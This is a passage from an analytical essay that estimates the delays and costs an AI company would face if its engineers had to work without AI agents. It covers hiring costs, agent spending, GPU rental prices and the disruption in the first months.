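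That covers every use of AI at the company, including preparing data, analysing experiments, writing evaluations and testing research ideas. Training infrastructure is only one part, so losing agents there alone should cause less delay. The middle estimate of 4.1 months is a little over half the total, which may be somewhat high. Kwa quotes Anthropic as saying in April that AI's acceleration was concentrated in engineering execution, but much of that engineering is for experiments and tools outside the training system.

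This check depends on the accuracy of METR's estimate. If AI's share stayed at 80%, a year of progress would take 1.2 years without AI at the low end of METR's range (an acceleration of 1.3) and 2.1 years at the high end (3). The high estimate of 12.5 months would hold only if the acceleration were near the top of this range and infrastructure work accounted for almost all of AI's contribution.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports two of METR's own reasons to suspect that 1.9 is too high: the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. However, Anthropic's engineers already used AI during the earlier period, so without it the company would progress somewhat more slowly than it did then.

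OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that progress on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The first rate is 1.17 times the second, so even if AI caused all of the difference, a 12-month project would take only two months longer without it. This comparison is weak because it uses two versions of the index over overlapping periods, and researchers were using AI throughout. It is still a reason not to assume that every AI company gains as much as Anthropic.

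The checks favour a delay of somewhere between one and eight months.

### Paying and finding the engineers

METR's rate of $150 an hour for expert work comes to $300,000 for a 2,000-hour year. Leading AI companies compete hard for people who can run large training jobs and give them much of their pay in shares, so the assumed cost here is $500,000 a year per engineer. If a team of 100 had to grow to 269, the extra 169 people would cost about $85 million a year.

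The company would also save what it spends on agents. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The average is higher because a tenth of researchers use at least $23,000 a day. If the next 40% use $2,400 each and the rest use nothing, the average is at least $3,260 a day, or $815,000 a year. For a team of 100, that is about $82 million a year, almost as much as the new engineers would cost.

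The real saving is probably much smaller, since list prices probably overstate OpenAI's own costs and AI prices have fallen quickly. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens every* cites an index in which the price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June 2026 to 99 cents on 5 September. If running the agents costs a third of list price, the company would save $27 million a year by not using them, and its larger team would cost a net $58 million a year.

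It could afford that. Anthropic's revenue over the latest 12 months was $6.6 million per employee, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Time is the bigger obstacle. A company that hired 15 suitable engineers a month would need about 11 months to find 169, and the 12-month project would be nearly over by then. New engineers also take up their colleagues' time. If each one trains for three months and needs a fifth of an experienced engineer's time, the 45 in training at once would occupy the equivalent of nine of the original 100 people.

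The staffing formula therefore applies to a company that started hiring about a year ahead. A company that lost its agents mid-project would suffer most of the delay no matter how much it was willing to pay.

Recruiting would be harder still if a law barred every AI company from using agents, since the companies would all be competing for the same engineers. If only one company lost its agents, it could hire from its competitors, but it would have to persuade their engineers to work without agents.

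Kernel experts would be the hardest to find. With s = 4 and a λ of 0.9, a group of eight would have to grow to 37. The 29 new experts would cost $14.5 million a year at $500,000 each, and probably more if companies were bidding against each other. A company could instead leave the minor kernels as they are, which might waste about 4% of its chip time. That is about $17 million a year for a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips at $3 per chip-hour, so the two options cost about the same. A company with a smaller cluster would do better to accept the slower kernels.

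### The cost of idle chips

Leaving chips idle has become more expensive during 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports rental prices from the data firm Silicon Data, and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices; Peers IREN, CRWV Jump* lists what the cloud company Nebius charges customers without a long contract.

| Chip | Silicon Data, August 2026 | Nebius, from 1 October 2026 |
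|---|---|---|
| H100 | close to $3 an hour | $4.50 |
| H200 | | $5.40 |
| B200 | $5.50–5.80 | $8.50 |
| B300 | | $9.50 |

The data firms disagree about how fast prices are rising. Silicon Data's price for a B200 started the year just under $5 and had risen by roughly 15% by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn Data figures, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that show increases since January of 120% for the B200, 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100.

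At the Nebius price, 2,048 B300 chips, the number Arcee AI used for Trinity Large, cost about $467,000 a day. Renting 16,384 H100s costs $1.2 million a day at $3 per chip per hour and $1.8 million at $4.50. Large companies with long contracts probably pay less, but they can't simply return the chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* says Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 and Amazon $110 billion through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity.

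Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day. The 169 extra engineers would cost $7 million a month, about 0.5% of monthly spending on compute and infrastructure. Much of the compute serves customers and would keep running without training engineers. But if slower engineering left 2% of the total compute idle, the idle compute would cost about four times as much as the extra engineers.

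The cost of a delay depends partly on how many chips would sit idle, which is uncertain. If the project's 3.6-month delay left 16,384 H100s idle throughout, at $3 an hour each, it would waste $129 million. If the company found other work for 85% of them, the waste would fall to $19 million. OpenAI reassigned that share of the compute its Astra-class models lost in August, and it expects compute freed by a restriction to move to other research in the same way. But its engineers still had agents to help set up the replacement experiments. A team without agents would find it harder to keep the chips busy, and its experiments might be less valuable.

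Releasing the model late could easily cost more than the engineers and the idle chips. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, or $3.7 billion a month on average. If a four-month delay lost the company just 2% of its revenue over those months, it would lose about $290 million. A company facing that loss would gladly pay for more engineers, which is another reason to think it would run out of engineers to hire before it ran out of budget.

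### The first weeks and the steady state

All these figures assume that people work at a constant speed without agents. They would be slower at first, while they learned the code that agents had written and took back the work they had delegated. The disruption would probably be worse than the one at OpenAI in July, when only one service was involved and the engineers still had their agents.

Suppose s is 5 in the first month of engineering, 3 in the second and 2 from then on. The 12-month project contains 3.6 months of engineering at the speed people work with agents. Without agents, engineers complete 0.2 months of that work in the first month and 0.33 in the second. The remaining 3.07 months of work take another 6.1 months, so engineering takes 8.1 months, compared with 7.2 if s had been 2 from the start. The initial disruption therefore adds 0.9 months, bringing the total delay to 4.5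 months.

A short project would be delayed more relative to its length. A three-month project with the same share of engineering would take 0.9 months longer at a steady s of 2, and 1.8 months longer with the disruption.

Chips are also most likely to sit idle in the first weeks without agents, because people haven't yet learned to diagnose failures in the current system by themselves. If a 16,384-chip run lost an extra 10% of its time during the first month, it would waste about $3.5 million at $3 per chip-hour. Pausing code changes before the agents are removed would avoid some of this waste, since engineers would have fewer recent changes to suspect when something fails.

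After that, s could rise or fall. Engineers would lower it by relearning old skills, simplifying the code and writing better conventional tools. But s compares human-only engineering with the best agents available, and the agents are still improving. If s rose from 2 to 3 over the next year, a 12-month project's delay relative to a competitor that still used agents would double from 3.6 to 7.2 months, even though the company's own engineers had not slowed down.
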